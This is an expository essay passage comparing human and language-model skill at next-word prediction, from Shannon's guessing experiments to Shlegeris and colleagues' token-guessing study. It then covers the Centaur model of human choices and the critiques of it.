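Shannon tested how well people could predict text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), three years after he had built imitations of English with random numbers. He asked a person to guess a hidden passage one letter at a time, counting spaces as letters, and revealed the right letter after each guess. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69 per cent. In another version, the person kept guessing until they found the right letter, and they needed one guess for 79 of 102 letters.

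Shannon estimated from the number of guesses people needed that the next letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information when a reader knows the previous 100. This is about as much uncertainty as a choice among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters. A random choice from 27 symbols would carry 4.8 bits, so readers clearly know a lot about what comes next in English. But guessing letters is easier than guessing words, because the first few letters of a word often make the rest easy to guess.

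In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with models. Sixty people read passages from the web and guessed the next token at each point, making 18,530 guesses. They were right 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. Even a very small model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice made little difference, since seven people who each made more than 500 guesses were right between 26 and 32 per cent of the time.

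Some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar way software divides words into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They also point out that training rewards language models for giving good probabilities to every possible token, which isn't quite the same task as guessing the single most likely one.

Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment the researchers had 54 people compare two tokens at a time and say how likely each was to be the right one. We can work out a probability from enough of these comparisons. If "late" is the true token, and "early" and "cancelled" are the only alternatives and each seem half as likely, then "late" has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. In practice, the researchers used a model to pick which alternatives to ask about. People again did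 worse than a small version of GPT-2. This result is less reliable than the first, because some participants found the scoring confusing and people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the comparison may also be unfair if models do better because they have learned more facts. That would still make them better predictors, but we couldn't conclude that they are better at using what they have learned.

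Goldstein and colleagues ran a similar test with the podcast from their brain study. Fifty people guessed each of its 5,113 words from the ten words before it. The average person was right 28 per cent of the time, and GPT-2 about 36 per cent. The published figures imply that the group's most popular guess was right about 37 per cent of the time, so a group can predict text much better than its typical member. The words that were easy for people to predict were mostly easy for GPT-2 too, with a correlation of 0.79.

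The evidence is mostly against the retort "so do you" if it means that people are skilled next-word predictors. People guess the next word far better than chance, but even a small language model beats most of them. The brain may make better predictions than people can report, which a test of explicit guessing wouldn't reveal.

The same people write fluent English. GPT-2 predicts text better than they do but writes much worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to consider everything that might come next. After "The meeting went", Nadia can write "badly" without knowing how often other people would write "well", "on" or "smoothly". She also knows how the meeting went, so she isn't guessing what somebody else would say.

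This doesn't conflict with the equivalence, because Nadia can have a next-step distribution without knowing what it is.

### Can one model forecast people's choices?

The equivalence doesn't imply that anyone could learn a person's next-step probabilities, or that one model could learn them for people in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build such a model, Centaur. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B on written records of the 160 experiments, which contained about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They left the original model's parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total, which they trained to predict the participants' responses but not the instructions.

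They then tested Centaur on people and experiments it hadn't seen. In the table, lower numbers mean better predictions. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64 for the choice the person made, and a loss of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of 0.57.

| test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| new participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
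| familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| game with three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

With new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model. In the test with a new story, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the original task. The test with three slot machines was a fairly small change, because the training data contained games with two and with more than three, though none with exactly three. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, because the researchers had deliberately left all such experiments out of the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there too, but we can't tell how a specialised model would have done.

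Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make a series of choices by itself. In a game with two slot machines, it scored an average of 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and they report that it explored about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues' results, described earlier, cast doubt on this similarity.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions given to participants. The researchers took four of the tasks where it had done best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still did better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last response, and doesn't truly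 understand the instructions.

The test with the instructions deleted is good evidence that Centaur can predict a lot from earlier choices alone. The false order is weaker evidence, because the record showed people choosing letters other than J. Someone who has already ignored an instruction many times will probably ignore it again, so a good predictor should give it little weight. Centaur also predicted less accurately with every altered version than with the original text, so it used some of the missing information. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's makers had not responded to the site's questions about these findings by publication.

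Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions the inference from similar behaviour to similar thinking. It seems right that predicting people's choices doesn't establish how they make them, since very different processes can produce the same choices.

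A more specific objection is that Centaur lacks ordinary human limits. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested it and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Critics complained that it could recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed, according to Science (2025). *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions, and that its makers didn't test it severely on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. These problems suggest that Centaur may match people's responses in the recorded experiments but not how they would respond in other situations.

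Binz and colleagues also argue, more modestly, that a model that predicts choices well can help psychologists develop theories. For example, if Centaur predicts a choice that an existing theory doesn't, psychologists can look for what the theory has missed. Centaur doesn't have to think as people do to be useful in this way, but its predictions do have to hold up in new experiments. They would also be much less useful if a simple rule based on people's previous choices did just as well. Even some of Centaur's critics value the collection of experiments behind it, which other researchers can use to test rival models.
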